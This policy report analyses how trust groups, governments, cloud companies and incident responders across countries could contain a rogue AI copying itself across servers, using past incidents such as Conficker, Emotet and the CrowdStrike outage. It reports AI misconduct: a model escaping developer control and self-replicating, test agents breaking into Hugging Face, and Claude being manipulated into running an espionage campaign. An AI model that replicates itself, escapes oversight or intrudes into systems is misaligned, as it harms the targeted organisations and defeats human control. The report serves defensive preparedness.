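Some engineers regard these communities as the internet's true emergency service, and the four incidents partly support this view. The people who joined in could usually read the evidence themselves and change the relevant system without a long chain of approvals. In *Risky Business*, Mathew and Cheshire (2017) studied everyday defense against address hijacking, spam and forged DNS answers, and similarly argued that it depends on trust between people as well as on technology. In *Cooperation and Learning in Information Security*, Mathew named three features of security work that make personal trust valuable: the problems are new, the information is confidential and each organization depends on others. The response to a runaway AI would share these features.

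These communities are small. One of Schmidt's interviewees estimated the core at 500 people and called even that "very optimistic," because the same names kept turning up in every group. The response to Conficker, a single worm, exhausted many of its volunteers, several of whom had full-time jobs and worked on it at night and on weekends. Piscitello warned that nobody had yet tested the system with two such emergencies at once.

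Adding people also creates problems. The manual for Trident, software that grew out of Ops-Trust, cites at least two people who thought trust began to fade once a group passed about 100 members. Ops-Trust had several times that many. The main Conficker list had at least 300 by late March 2009, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams, which made the work manageable but left each team less aware of what the others were doing. An AI that had stolen one member's email account could read the group's messages and also ask for blocks.

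Trust groups also have limited coverage. Even if NSP-SEC's 250 members had all worked for different carriers, they would have represented about 2% of the 11,115 carriers in the June 2026 routing report. That figure understates their reach, since members tended to come from large networks, but it suggests that many smaller carriers have no one in such a group. The Conficker group had this problem with country registries, some of which were small university or government offices where running the domain was only part of someone's job.

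Members also have no mandate. One told the Rendon Group, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." This was tolerable when most registries were willing to cooperate. Persuasion can eventually move even reluctant networks. *Peer(ing) pressure* (2025) describes a campaign that made real progress against a cybercrime problem that had troubled network engineers for over thirty years. With a rogue AI, however, members would have only hours to persuade networks to act.

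In the four incidents, operators blocked a port, lists of addresses, a false route and domain names. None of these incidents required them to cut off a large network on purpose.

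## What national response teams and government crisis plans can do

Governments can give orders, at least within their own borders, while engineers in trust communities can only ask for help. Most governments also have a national response team, which collects reports of attacks, warns likely victims and talks to its counterparts abroad. Since the 2007 attacks on Estonia, governments have built many more channels and crisis plans, partly so that the next victim would not have to rely on a chance introduction to get help.

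In the twenty-country case, a warning would have to get from the cloud company that notices the AI at two in the morning to people in nineteen other countries who can disconnect machines. Whether the machines are disconnected in time depends on who belongs to each warning channel, what activates it, and what its members can do when they receive the message.

### The standing channels

Response teams founded FIRST, their worldwide association, in 1990, after a worm the year before had exposed how badly they communicated. It has more than 800 member teams from governments, companies and universities. Existing members sponsor new ones, much as on NSP-SEC, and FIRST gives all members a directory and common rules for marking how widely a message may be shared. It can't order a member to block anything. Politics has also affected membership. In March 2022 FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian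 teams, so a warning about copies in Moscow would have had to go through another channel.

Regional networks are smaller, and some have kept rivals as members. APCERT, the Asia-Pacific network, includes teams from mainland China, Taiwan, Japan and Australia. If the Japanese team finds the AI on a server in Malaysia, it can ask the Malaysian team to have the server taken offline. The Malaysian team may then have to persuade the hosting company, because many national teams have no power over private networks.

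Police have their own network under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that requires each of its roughly 80 member countries to keep a contact available at all hours. These contacts give technical advice, help locate suspects and arrange for companies to preserve data for at least 60 days. Preserving data wouldn't contain an AI, because a company could copy a server's data and leave the AI running. The network is also meant for criminal investigations, so it is poorly suited to an AI with no criminal behind it, though the AI's break-ins would probably be enough to open a case. China, Russia and India have not joined the convention. A UN cybercrime treaty that opened for signature in 2025 would create a similar network once 40 countries have ratified it.

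Diplomats have had a UN directory of contacts since May 2024. More than 100 countries have nominated people, usually one diplomat and one technical expert, and the UN periodically sends test messages to see who answers. In July 2025, UN members agreed on a permanent forum for cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, which was to start work in 2026. It holds a plenary session each year and decides by consensus, which suits slow negotiations over rules. In an emergency, the directory would be more useful, because a minister could at least find someone to ask whether a neighboring country is cutting cables on purpose.

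In 2023, NATO set up a scheme through which allies can help one another remotely during a serious cyber incident. An ally must request help, and the others decide what to give. Foreign experts could examine infected machines for a small country whose own staff were overwhelmed, but NATO would not gain control of that country's carriers.

The table also includes three EU arrangements.

| Channel | Who belongs | What starts it | Speed | Can it give orders? |
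|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Over 800 response teams | A message from any member | No deadline | No |
| APCERT | Teams from more than 20 Asia-Pacific economies | A member's request | No fixed deadline | No |
| Budapest network | Police and justice contacts in about 80 countries | A criminal investigation | Contacts available at all hours | Only what national law allows, mainly to preserve data |
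| UN directory | Contacts from over 100 countries | A government's message | Voluntary | No |
| NATO support | 32 allies | An ally's request | No public deadline | No |
| EU CSIRTs network | National response teams and the team for EU institutions | The network's own decision | No fixed deadline | No |
| EU-CyCLONe | National cyber crisis authorities | The network's own decision | No fixed deadline | No |
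| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Security companies under contract | A government's request | Help within 24 hours | No |

The last column is nearly all "no." For actual orders, a warning has to leave these channels and enter some country's own system.

### The European Union

The EU has the most developed plan for a crisis in several countries. If the cloud company falls under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, it must send its national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The warning should state whether the company suspects an attack and whether other countries could be affected. The company must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. National officials must tell other affected EU countries without undue delay.

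The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), usually called the Cyber Blueprint, describes what happens next. It classes an incident as large-scale if the incident exceeds one country's ability to respond or significantly affects at least two countries, so the twenty-country case would qualify almost immediately. The national response teams compare technical evidence in the CSIRTs network. EU-CyCLONe, a network of the officials who manage cyber crises in each country, assesses the damage, suggests measures and briefs ministers. If the crisis grows, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency can activate the EU's general arrangements for political crises.

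Each of the two networks decides for itself whether to activate, so the technical experts could be on alert while the crisis officials are not. Member states keep primary responsibility for the response. The Blueprint is a Council recommendation, so it is not binding, and it mostly describes who should inform whom.

Under NIS2, national authorities can give binding instructions to companies classed as essential, including measures to prevent or remedy an incident, and set a deadline. Among them are large cloud providers, carriers, exchange points and domain registries. Cloud and DNS companies answer to the country where they have their main EU establishment, so if German officials found the AI on servers belonging to a company with its European headquarters in Dublin, they would have to ask the Irish authorities to act. In principle, one Irish instruction could then cover that company's machines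 across the EU. But these powers are mainly for enforcing security rules, and using them overnight on the word of a foreign government would be unusual.

The Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private incident-response companies contracted by the EU. Under the Blueprint, they should start work within 24 hours of a government's request. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) announced in June that Ukraine had also gained access to the Reserve. The Reserve is better suited to cleanup than to containment, and something like it would have helped the Conficker group. Its companies can help a hospital find and remove a copy of the AI, but they have no authority over the carrier that connects the hospital.

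Parts of this system are unfinished. The EU's Court of Auditors reviewed it in September 2026 and found it "only partially effective," according to a Spanish summary posted by the documentation center CDE Universitat de València (2026). *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that national security laws limit what governments can share and that nobody has formally defined how the response teams and EU-CyCLONe should divide their work. Many countries have also been slow to write NIS2 into national law.

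The EU's early-warning system was still not fully operational after about 20 months, according to Euronews' *The EU spent billions on a cyberattack shield* (2026). Two of its cross-border monitoring hubs had not begun operating because of procurement delays. The system also lacked a common way to classify incidents. The Blueprint gave EU-CyCLONe until June 2027 to agree on a single severity scale, so for now one member state could treat an incident as an emergency while another treats it as routine.

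EU institutions have until the end of 2027 to agree on a shared set of secure communication tools. The Council also wanted governments to prepare for a crisis in which the internet and telephone networks fail. This preparation is especially important for containment, because a large containment action could itself cause those networks to fail.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amending NIS2 and giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a stronger operational role in both networks, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026). That might improve the flow of information, but ENISA would still rely on national authorities to take action.

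### The United States

The US National Cyber Incident Response Plan of December 2016 gives the FBI the lead in pursuing attackers and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims, a job now done mostly by CISA. The intelligence agencies work out who is responsible and what may come next. In a serious incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group at the direction of the National Security Council or at the request of at least two agencies. Companies can take part. The group coordinates its members' existing powers but does not give them new ones.

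An agency that has the power to act can move fast. On December 13, 2020, the public learned that spies had hidden a back door in network software from SolarWinds. That evening, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products and to report by noon the next day that they had done so. Containing a self-copying AI would require roughly this speed, but CISA can give such orders only to federal civilian agencies.

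The US government took much longer to act on private networks a few months later. Microsoft disclosed in early March 2021 that attackers were breaking into Exchange email servers. In April, more than a month after the disclosure, the FBI removed the attackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned servers. It needed a court's permission and acted only on servers in the United States. An old wartime provision of US communications law might give the president wider control over networks, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet and when it would apply.

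CISA published a draft update of the response plan in December 2024, partly to give companies and local governments a clearer role, and took comments into February 2025. A year after the draft appeared, CISA had not published a final version, so the existing plan, which was written before Congress created CISA in 2018, remained in place.

In January 2025 CISA also published a playbook for sharing information about attacks involving AI. It came out of two tabletop exercises in 2024 with AI companies, government agencies and foreign partners. It lists what a company should report if someone attacks its AI system, from signs of intrusion to the model and data affected, and explains how CISA will pass the information on. Taking part is voluntary. The playbook mainly concerns attacks on AI systems, whereas in the twenty-country case the AI is the attacker. Its checklists would still help, because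 a carrier that has never heard of the model needs to know what the model's traffic looks like.

Some Europeans are urged to copy the American approach. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that CISA's automated system sends technical warning signs to other organizations in real time, and that its partnership with companies adds playbooks and quick exchanges. This is an advantage over a 24-hour reporting form. However, it relies on companies' willingness to share, and the 2015 law that shields them from some lawsuits for sharing lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025. Automated sharing also works best when the same address or file appears in many places, so an AI that changed servers every hour would make many of the warnings out of date.

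### China

China divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials have used this framework for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics, and are now extending it to AI. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for mass monitoring and prevention.

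In September 2025 TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. They also give steps for each of four phases, in which a company should prepare in advance, monitor its models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when it finds a problem, and review its response afterward.

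Zhang and colleagues found that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures. Their own comparison was with fire: they were more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. That is a sensible priority, but emergency containment is the fire escape, and even a proposal for improving China's AI emergency system spends little time on it. (Plans written specifically for loss of control are rare anywhere.)

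China requires much faster incident reporting than the EU or the United States. Since November 1, 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a sufficiently serious incident to their regulator and the police within an hour. For the gravest incidents, the regulator then has 30 minutes to inform the national internet authority and the Ministry of Public Security. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet authority, which has another hour to report a grave incident upward. Operators can report what they know and add the cause later.

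China's government can also give orders that most others cannot. Under its Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, the national cabinet, can decide on or approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular region. In the twenty-country case, China might therefore contain the copies on its territory faster than the EU or the United States could contain theirs. Other governments might not hear about it, because the one-hour and four-hour reports go to Chinese authorities, who can choose whether to warn anyone through APCERT, diplomats or the US-China incident channel.

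### What the exercises tested

Europe rehearsed something close to internet-scale failure in its first joint exercise, Cyber Europe 2010. In the scenario, the links between countries failed one after another, and officials from 22 countries had to work together to keep traffic moving. Afterward, 55% of the countries were not confident that they could quickly find the right contact in a real crisis, even with the directories they had, a problem Estonia had faced three years earlier.

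ENISA has held the exercise roughly every two years since. The latest edition, on June 10 and 11, 2026, was the first EU-wide test of the Blueprint, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) describes a scenario in which attackers disrupted port logistics and ship navigation, stopped cross-border trains and hit ticket offices with ransomware, while activists spread disinformation based on stolen passenger data. More than 5,000 people took part. Participants had to request help from the Cybersecurity Reserve, which no previous Cyber Europe had tested.

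ENISA planned to publish the lessons in after-action reports. Its June announcement doesn't report how long anything took, so it gives no evidence about whether the Blueprint works within hours. It does show that the EU can gather thousands of people to practice when they know the date in advance. ENISA's *CE26 Player Guide* lists building trust among participants as one of three goals, which seems well chosen after Estonia. But trust between two ministries will be of little help to a carrier's night engineer unless someone introduces her too.

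APCERT's yearly drills are shorter and closer to actual containment work. Teams analyze malicious code, notify victims and ask their counterparts in other economies to help shut down the attackers' servers. Recent drills have covered supply-chain attacks and advanced hacking groups, and the 2025 drill combined ransomware with generative AI. APCERT's public summaries describe what the teams practiced but include little about how long foreign shutdowns took or how often they failed, which would be the most useful numbers for the twenty-country case. Few governments object to shutting down a criminal's server in a drill, so the scenarios also make cooperation easy.

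In the published scenarios of these cross-border exercises, criminals, activists or states were behind the attacks, even when they used AI, and no AI acted alone. The RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues described did include rogue AI agents, but its players represented only the US government. No public exercise appears to have had officials from several countries practice a joint response to a rogue AI.

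### Reports in days, decisions in hours

The broadest recent survey of government readiness suggests that this gap is typical. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, rated 24 countries on 22 aspects of AI governance, using public documents up to August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only around 40% had them for responding to incidents and recovering from them. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for cross-border warnings and joint exercises.

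These figures describe AI governance in general and should not be read as a ranking of emergency plans. A country would score badly if its good plan were secret, and might score well for an impressive document that nobody has read since it was written. Still, cross-border warnings need prepared people in both countries. Less than 30% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements, which means seven at most. Seven countries form 21 of the 276 possible pairs, so both sides would have stable arrangements in fewer than 8% of pairs.

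Legal deadlines for reporting an incident vary just as much.

| Rule | Who must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2025 reporting rule | Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
| China's 2025 reporting rule | Most other network operators | 4 hours |
| EU's NIS2 | Companies in important sectors | 24 hours |
| California's AI law | Large AI developers, if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours |
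| New York's AI law | Large AI developers | 72 hours |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | AI developers, after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | AI developers, after a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The five-day limit is the most surprising because it applies when a model copies itself out of its developer's control, which the EU code counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer could have five days to tell the authorities, even though it may know more than anyone about what the escaped model looks like and how it behaves. The limit would be two days if the model had already caused grave damage to a power grid.

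At the pace of Palisade's test, one copy would become about three by the deadline for a report from Chinese critical infrastructure to reach the national authorities. The slower Chinese reporting route takes up to five hours, by which time there would be nearly 50 copies. Growth at the same rate would produce more than 100 million copies by the EU's 24-hour limit, but the AI would run out of suitable machines long before then. A 24-hour warning would arrive before there were 100 copies only if the number of copies doubled no faster than about every 3.6 hours, a quarter of the rate in the test.

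Ordinary attacks are also speeding up. ENISA warned in November that AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

These deadlines are the latest a company may report, and it can telephone sooner. Lawmakers also set them for other purposes, such as finding further victims, comparing evidence and checking whether companies protect their customers. A 24-hour report could be valuable on the second day of a rogue AI emergency, when responders are looking for copies they missed. But a report that arrives days later is too late for the first decision, and even 24 hours is too long if the AI spreads about as fast as in Palisade's test.

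Shorter reporting deadlines would help less than they seem to, because they run only from when a company realizes that something is wrong. A one-hour rule would not have helped anyone notice the Drift theft sooner. It might also produce many half-understood reports, and a national team with three people on the night shift would have to find the one about a model copying itself.

A government that receives a complete and accurate report must still decide whether to act on it. If an official in Brasília learns at 3 a.m. that a European agency wants a Brazilian network cut off, she must decide whether the evidence justifies it and whether Brazilian law allows it. None of the channels or deadlines described here requires her to answer before morning.

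## Cloud and security companies as responders across borders

A cloud company can often act in another country without asking an official there. If the AI in the twenty-country case had rented servers from one provider in Brazil, Germany and Singapore, a single security team could switch them all off from one location.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the widest reach. In the last quarter of 2025 they received 28%, 21% and 14% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group data in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the second quarter of 2026 their combined share had risen from 63% to 67%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Spending is only a rough guide to how many machines they could switch off, and the figures exclude office servers and home devices that people own.

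Large technology companies see attacks on customers worldwide. Microsoft received 24 trillion signals a day from devices and cloud services in 2022, so a suspicious program on a computer in Poland could help it recognize the same program in Kenya. Microsoft can then send customers' machines a signature, a description that antivirus software uses to spot malware, which the machines install without anyone logging in to them.

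A cloud company can suspend a customer's account without a court order. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, lets the company do so immediately if the customer's activity poses a security risk to others.

Cloud providers cannot suspend office servers. A security company's signature for the AI's files would help there only if the servers ran that company's software, and only until the AI changed its files enough to avoid a match.

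### Ukraine gave its permission

Microsoft detected destructive malware in Ukraine several hours before Russia's invasion on February 24, 2022, and immediately warned the Ukrainian government. Within three hours of the discovery, it had added signatures for the malware, which it called FoxBlade, to its Defender antivirus software, according to Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* (2022). A senior executive also contacted the White House, OODA Loop (2022) reported. If an AI copied itself at the pace of Palisade's test, one copy would become about ten in three hours. Responders could still cope with ten copies, but the EU's 24-hour deadline for an early warning would be most of a day away.

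Microsoft Defender has a setting that stops unfamiliar programs from changing protected files. An organization's own staff normally turn it on, but this was difficult and sometimes dangerous in wartime Ukraine. The government later used special legal measures to let Microsoft turn the setting on remotely across the country instead, according to the company's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Microsoft already had the technical means to do this, but it waited for the government's authority.

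Amazon's work also depended on a vote by Ukraine's parliament, a week before the invasion, to let government data leave the country. Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials on Thursday, the day of the invasion, and the company's rugged storage devices reached Ukraine by early Sunday, according to Amazon (2022). Each could hold up to 80 terabytes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had moved more than 10 petabytes to its data centers, enough to fill 125 of the devices. The transfers prepared Ukraine for recovery more than containment, but a government with copies abroad can more readily disconnect an infected server at home.

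Google (2022) reported that by early March it was shielding more than 150 Ukrainian websites from floods of junk traffic. It also turned off live traffic information on its maps of Ukraine to protect people there and stopped accepting new cloud customers in Russia.

In April 2022, Microsoft and the Slovak security company ESET helped Ukraine stop a cyberattack meant to cut power to millions of people, Fortune (2022) reported. An attack earlier in the war had knocked out satellite service for Ukraine's military and police. Microsoft judged that defenses had held far more often than they had failed, but its assessment partly covered its own products.

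A more important reason for caution is that the companies, though fast, faced an attacker that limited the spread of its own malware, whereas a self-copying AI would try to spread. Microsoft found that Russia had carefully confined its destructive malware to chosen networks inside Ukraine, unlike the self-spreading NotPetya malware of 2017, which did damage around the world.

### Botnets that came back

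Companies and police have more experience with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Emotet, one of the largest, infected computers through email attachments. Its operators then sold access to those computers to other criminals, who installed ransomware and other malware.

In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Infected computers regularly fetched updates from these servers, so police replaced the malware there with their own file. The computers downloaded it automatically, and it cut them off from the criminals. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The FBI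 also told more than 20 American hosting companies and authorities in more than 50 countries which servers Emotet had compromised. A group of volunteer researchers called Cryptolaemus had helped police map the network. In April, police made the infected computers delete Emotet.

Emotet returned in November 2021. The file police had used to delete it left other malware on the computers, including TrickBot, which began reinstalling Emotet on machines it already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). A group of companies had taken down 94% of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the following 11 months.

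Police have had to act repeatedly against this kind of malware in a campaign called Operation Endgame. Fortune (2024) reported the first action, and Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* describes several later ones.

| Action | Main results |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 servers, over 2,000 domains, four arrests |
| May 2025 | About 300 servers, 650 domains, arrest warrants for 20 people |
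| November 2025 | 1,025 servers, 20 domains |
| June 2026 | 326 servers, 142 domains, nearly 15,000 infected websites cleaned |
| November 2026 | 235 servers, over 6 million stolen logins found |

Zorz (2026), in *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, gives the figures for the latest action. Nine countries took part, and their targets included StealC, a password-stealing program that the June action had already hit, according to Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. The May 2025 action also targeted successors to groups from the year before. Repeated strikes may still be worthwhile because criminals lose time and money, but they don't show that anyone can remove such a network permanently.

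The Operation Endgame actions were planned in advance, not emergency responses. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, had supported the campaign since 2022, about two years before the first strike. It also brought all the authorities together to plan the June 2026 action, according to *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Police could choose the date because the criminals weren't expecting them.

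About 20 companies and nonprofits help with Endgame. In June 2026, Microsoft contributed partly by suing five unknown people in Florida as "John Does." It identified more than 200 domains and addresses that controlled StealC and a related program, Amadey, then acted against them through court orders, domain seizures and notices to hosting companies (Microsoft, 2026). A Florida court has little power over a domain registry in another country, so the nonprofit Shadowserver worked with police abroad to take over other StealC domains, according to its *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026).

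The courts can move fairly quickly when a company arrives with its evidence ready. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* describes a case the company filed on May 13, 2025, against Lumma, another password stealer. On May 21, Microsoft announced that it had acted against about 2,300 domains. Eight days would still be far too slow for the twenty-country case.

The technical problem would also be harder. Infected computers in a botnet usually get commands from a few servers, so whoever seizes those servers can cut off a million computers at once. Copies of an AI might not need central commands, so responders would have to find every copy or something all the copies needed, such as one cloud account or a set of stolen payment cards.

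Some copies might also run on hardware that no cloud company can suspend. In March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets made up of more than three million devices, mostly home equipment such as routers, web cameras and video recorders. Amazon and Google were among the companies that helped, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). They could help find and cut off the control servers, but the infected devices didn't run on cloud accounts that they could suspend. AI containment could face the same problem, since cheap TV boxes can now run capable models.

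### An AI attack stopped at the account

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an attack that used its own model, Claude, and had to contain it. The attackers, whom Anthropic described as sponsored by the Chinese state, had pretended to be security staff testing defenses. They tried to break into the computers of roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

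Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and shared evidence with the authorities. It did not publish when it warned each victim, so the best available upper limit on the delay is ten days, though some may have heard much sooner.

In one example, Claude took between one and four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, break in and explore the network, with two to ten minutes of human review. Ten days is long enough for 60 consecutive four-hour attacks, though the bans presumably stopped many of them. Investigators also had to work out what the attackers had done before they could tell victims anything useful. Anthropic used Claude to analyze the data, which may be the only practical way to keep up with an attacker this fast.

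The case is a partly encouraging precedent for a rogue AI, because the attack needed Anthropic's servers and Anthropic could ban an account without persuading a carrier or a foreign ministry. It would have had no such control over a stolen copy of Claude on someone else's hardware, or over an open model like the one Palisade tested. Closing the accounts also didn't necessarily get the attackers out of their victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, so each victim still had to check its own systems.

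### Customers caught by the switch

A company that acts this widely can also make mistakes on a large scale. On June 30, 2014, Microsoft took control of 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company in Nevada. No-IP gave people fixed names for devices whose numerical addresses kept changing, such as home security cameras. Criminals used some of those names to control malware. Microsoft had persuaded a federal court to hand over the domains without first hearing from No-IP. No-IP said Microsoft had never asked it to block the malicious names.

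Microsoft planned to block the criminals' names and let everyone else's traffic through. According to No-IP, Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the volume, and about four million names stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said the next morning that it had restored service, but No-IP said customers were still offline. No-IP regained control of the domains within days. In a settlement on July 9, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals and acknowledged that its error had cut off some customers.

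The court's involvement didn't prevent this. The judge had heard only one side and had no easy way to test whether Microsoft's servers could handle the job. In a rogue AI emergency, a court would have less time to hear the other side or test a company's systems.

Two disputes in 2025 raised a different worry, that a foreign government might act against a customer through its software supplier. In February the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but did not say who had disconnected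 him. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost access to its Microsoft email and Teams accounts in July, days after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that Microsoft had acted without notice and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within about a week and said it was in talks with the EU about continuing service.

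In the first case, an American company was dealing with American sanctions against one man. In the second, it suspended service to an entire Indian company after a decision in Brussels, so the pressure doesn't always come from a supplier's home government. The customers were in much the same position, since neither the court nor the refinery had a say in the sanctions that affected its email.

Microsoft had tried to calm such fears in April 2025 by promising to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise makes sense for a customer worried about sanctions, but it could hinder a genuine emergency order to shut down a whole European data center. It would probably not affect the suspension of one account that an AI was using.

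### What US law lets companies do

US policy encourages companies to disrupt attackers but doesn't let them hack back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorization. It exempts lawfully authorized police and intelligence work, but not a company pursuing an attacker. Google could delete a rogue AI from its own cloud, but it would risk prosecution if it broke into a hospital's server to delete another copy, even to help the hospital.

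The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information set a similar limit. It authorized companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with their written consent, but not measures that would substantially harm anyone else's systems. Bills to give victims more freedom to strike back have failed in Congress.

The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt hostile networks. But a strategy can't amend a criminal statute, so companies must still rely on their own systems, their contracts, the courts and the police. Foreign law may restrict them further, and they could face claims from customers they cut off by mistake.

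### Enough reach, too little mandate?

One view is that only cloud and security companies can respond in time. Past response times support this. Microsoft protected computers against FoxBlade within three hours, while the head of Estonia's response team needed eleven days and a lucky introduction to get foreign help in 2007. A government that wanted to protect millions of computers overnight would probably have to ask the same few companies to do it. Four months into the war in Ukraine, Microsoft argued that companies have a heightened responsibility to defend cyberspace because they own and operate much of it.

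Critics answer that speed doesn't give a company the right to decide. Voters can't remove Microsoft's security team, and a customer in Nairobi has little influence over a company whose executives are subject to American courts and sanctions. Microsoft itself wrote during the first week of the war that "we are a company and not a government or a country."

The companies can also be victims. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, and the State Department noticed before Microsoft did. A US government review board later called the intrusion preventable. An AI that got into a company's update system could spread itself through the defenders' fastest channel, which is less far-fetched now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. Mistakes can spread through the same channel, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in July 2024.

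The critics are right that these companies lack a mandate, but that matters more for some actions than for others. Few people would object if a cloud provider suspended an account that an AI had opened with a stolen credit card. The contract already allows it, and waiting for a minister to approve it would only give the AI more time. Suspending a hospital's account because the AI had broken into it is harder to justify, and changing settings on machines throughout a foreign country is harder still.

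Microsoft did change such settings to protect people in Ukraine, with the Ukrainian government's consent. This is largely why the episode caused much less anger than the Nayara suspension. In the twenty-country case, the company might need similar permission from twenty governments, most of which would not have had weeks of warning, as Ukraine did when an army gathered at its border.

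## How fast responders acted in the CrowdStrike outage and the Hugging Face intrusion

Unlike Ukraine, customers of the American security firm CrowdStrike had no warning before a faulty update crashed millions of their computers on July 19, 2024. Two years later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. Both incidents left unusually detailed records of who did what and when, so each part of the response can be timed.

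### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to stop, days to repair

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches for attacks from inside the core of Windows. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. That day, it sent one that required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside the input data, and Windows crashed.

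CrowdStrike sent out the faulty file at 04:09 UTC, early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. It replaced the file with a good version at 05:27, according to its *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). Computers that came online after that were not affected.

About 8.5 million machines had already crashed, by the estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is roughly 109,000 a minute. Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (2024) reported that the crashed machines made up less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

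CrowdStrike didn't need anyone's permission to withdraw the file, because its own engineers had made it and controlled the only channel through which it spread. The file couldn't copy itself or hide, and nobody wanted to keep it, so this was close to the easiest case for containment. If responders could stop a rogue AI as quickly, and it copied itself at the pace seen in Palisade's test, they would face about three copies.

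After the file was withdrawn, most of the computers that had already loaded it still crashed every time they started, usually before they could download the good version. Restarting them repeatedly sometimes worked, and Microsoft reported that some virtual machines needed as many as 15 attempts. Otherwise, someone had to start the machine in a repair mode, delete the file and restart it. Many machines had encrypted disks, so that person also needed the disk's own 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too.

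If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million machines would have taken more than two million hours, or about a thousand people working for a year. Thousands of IT departments did the work at the same time. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and worked with CrowdStrike on an automated fix, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Microsoft also released a USB repair tool that staff could carry from machine to machine.

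By the evening of July 29, about 99% as many Windows machines were connected to CrowdStrike as before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That was almost eleven days after the faulty file went out, 200 times as long as CrowdStrike took to withdraw it. The 99% includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still down may have been well above 1%. However, the number of connected machines normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was probably nearly complete.

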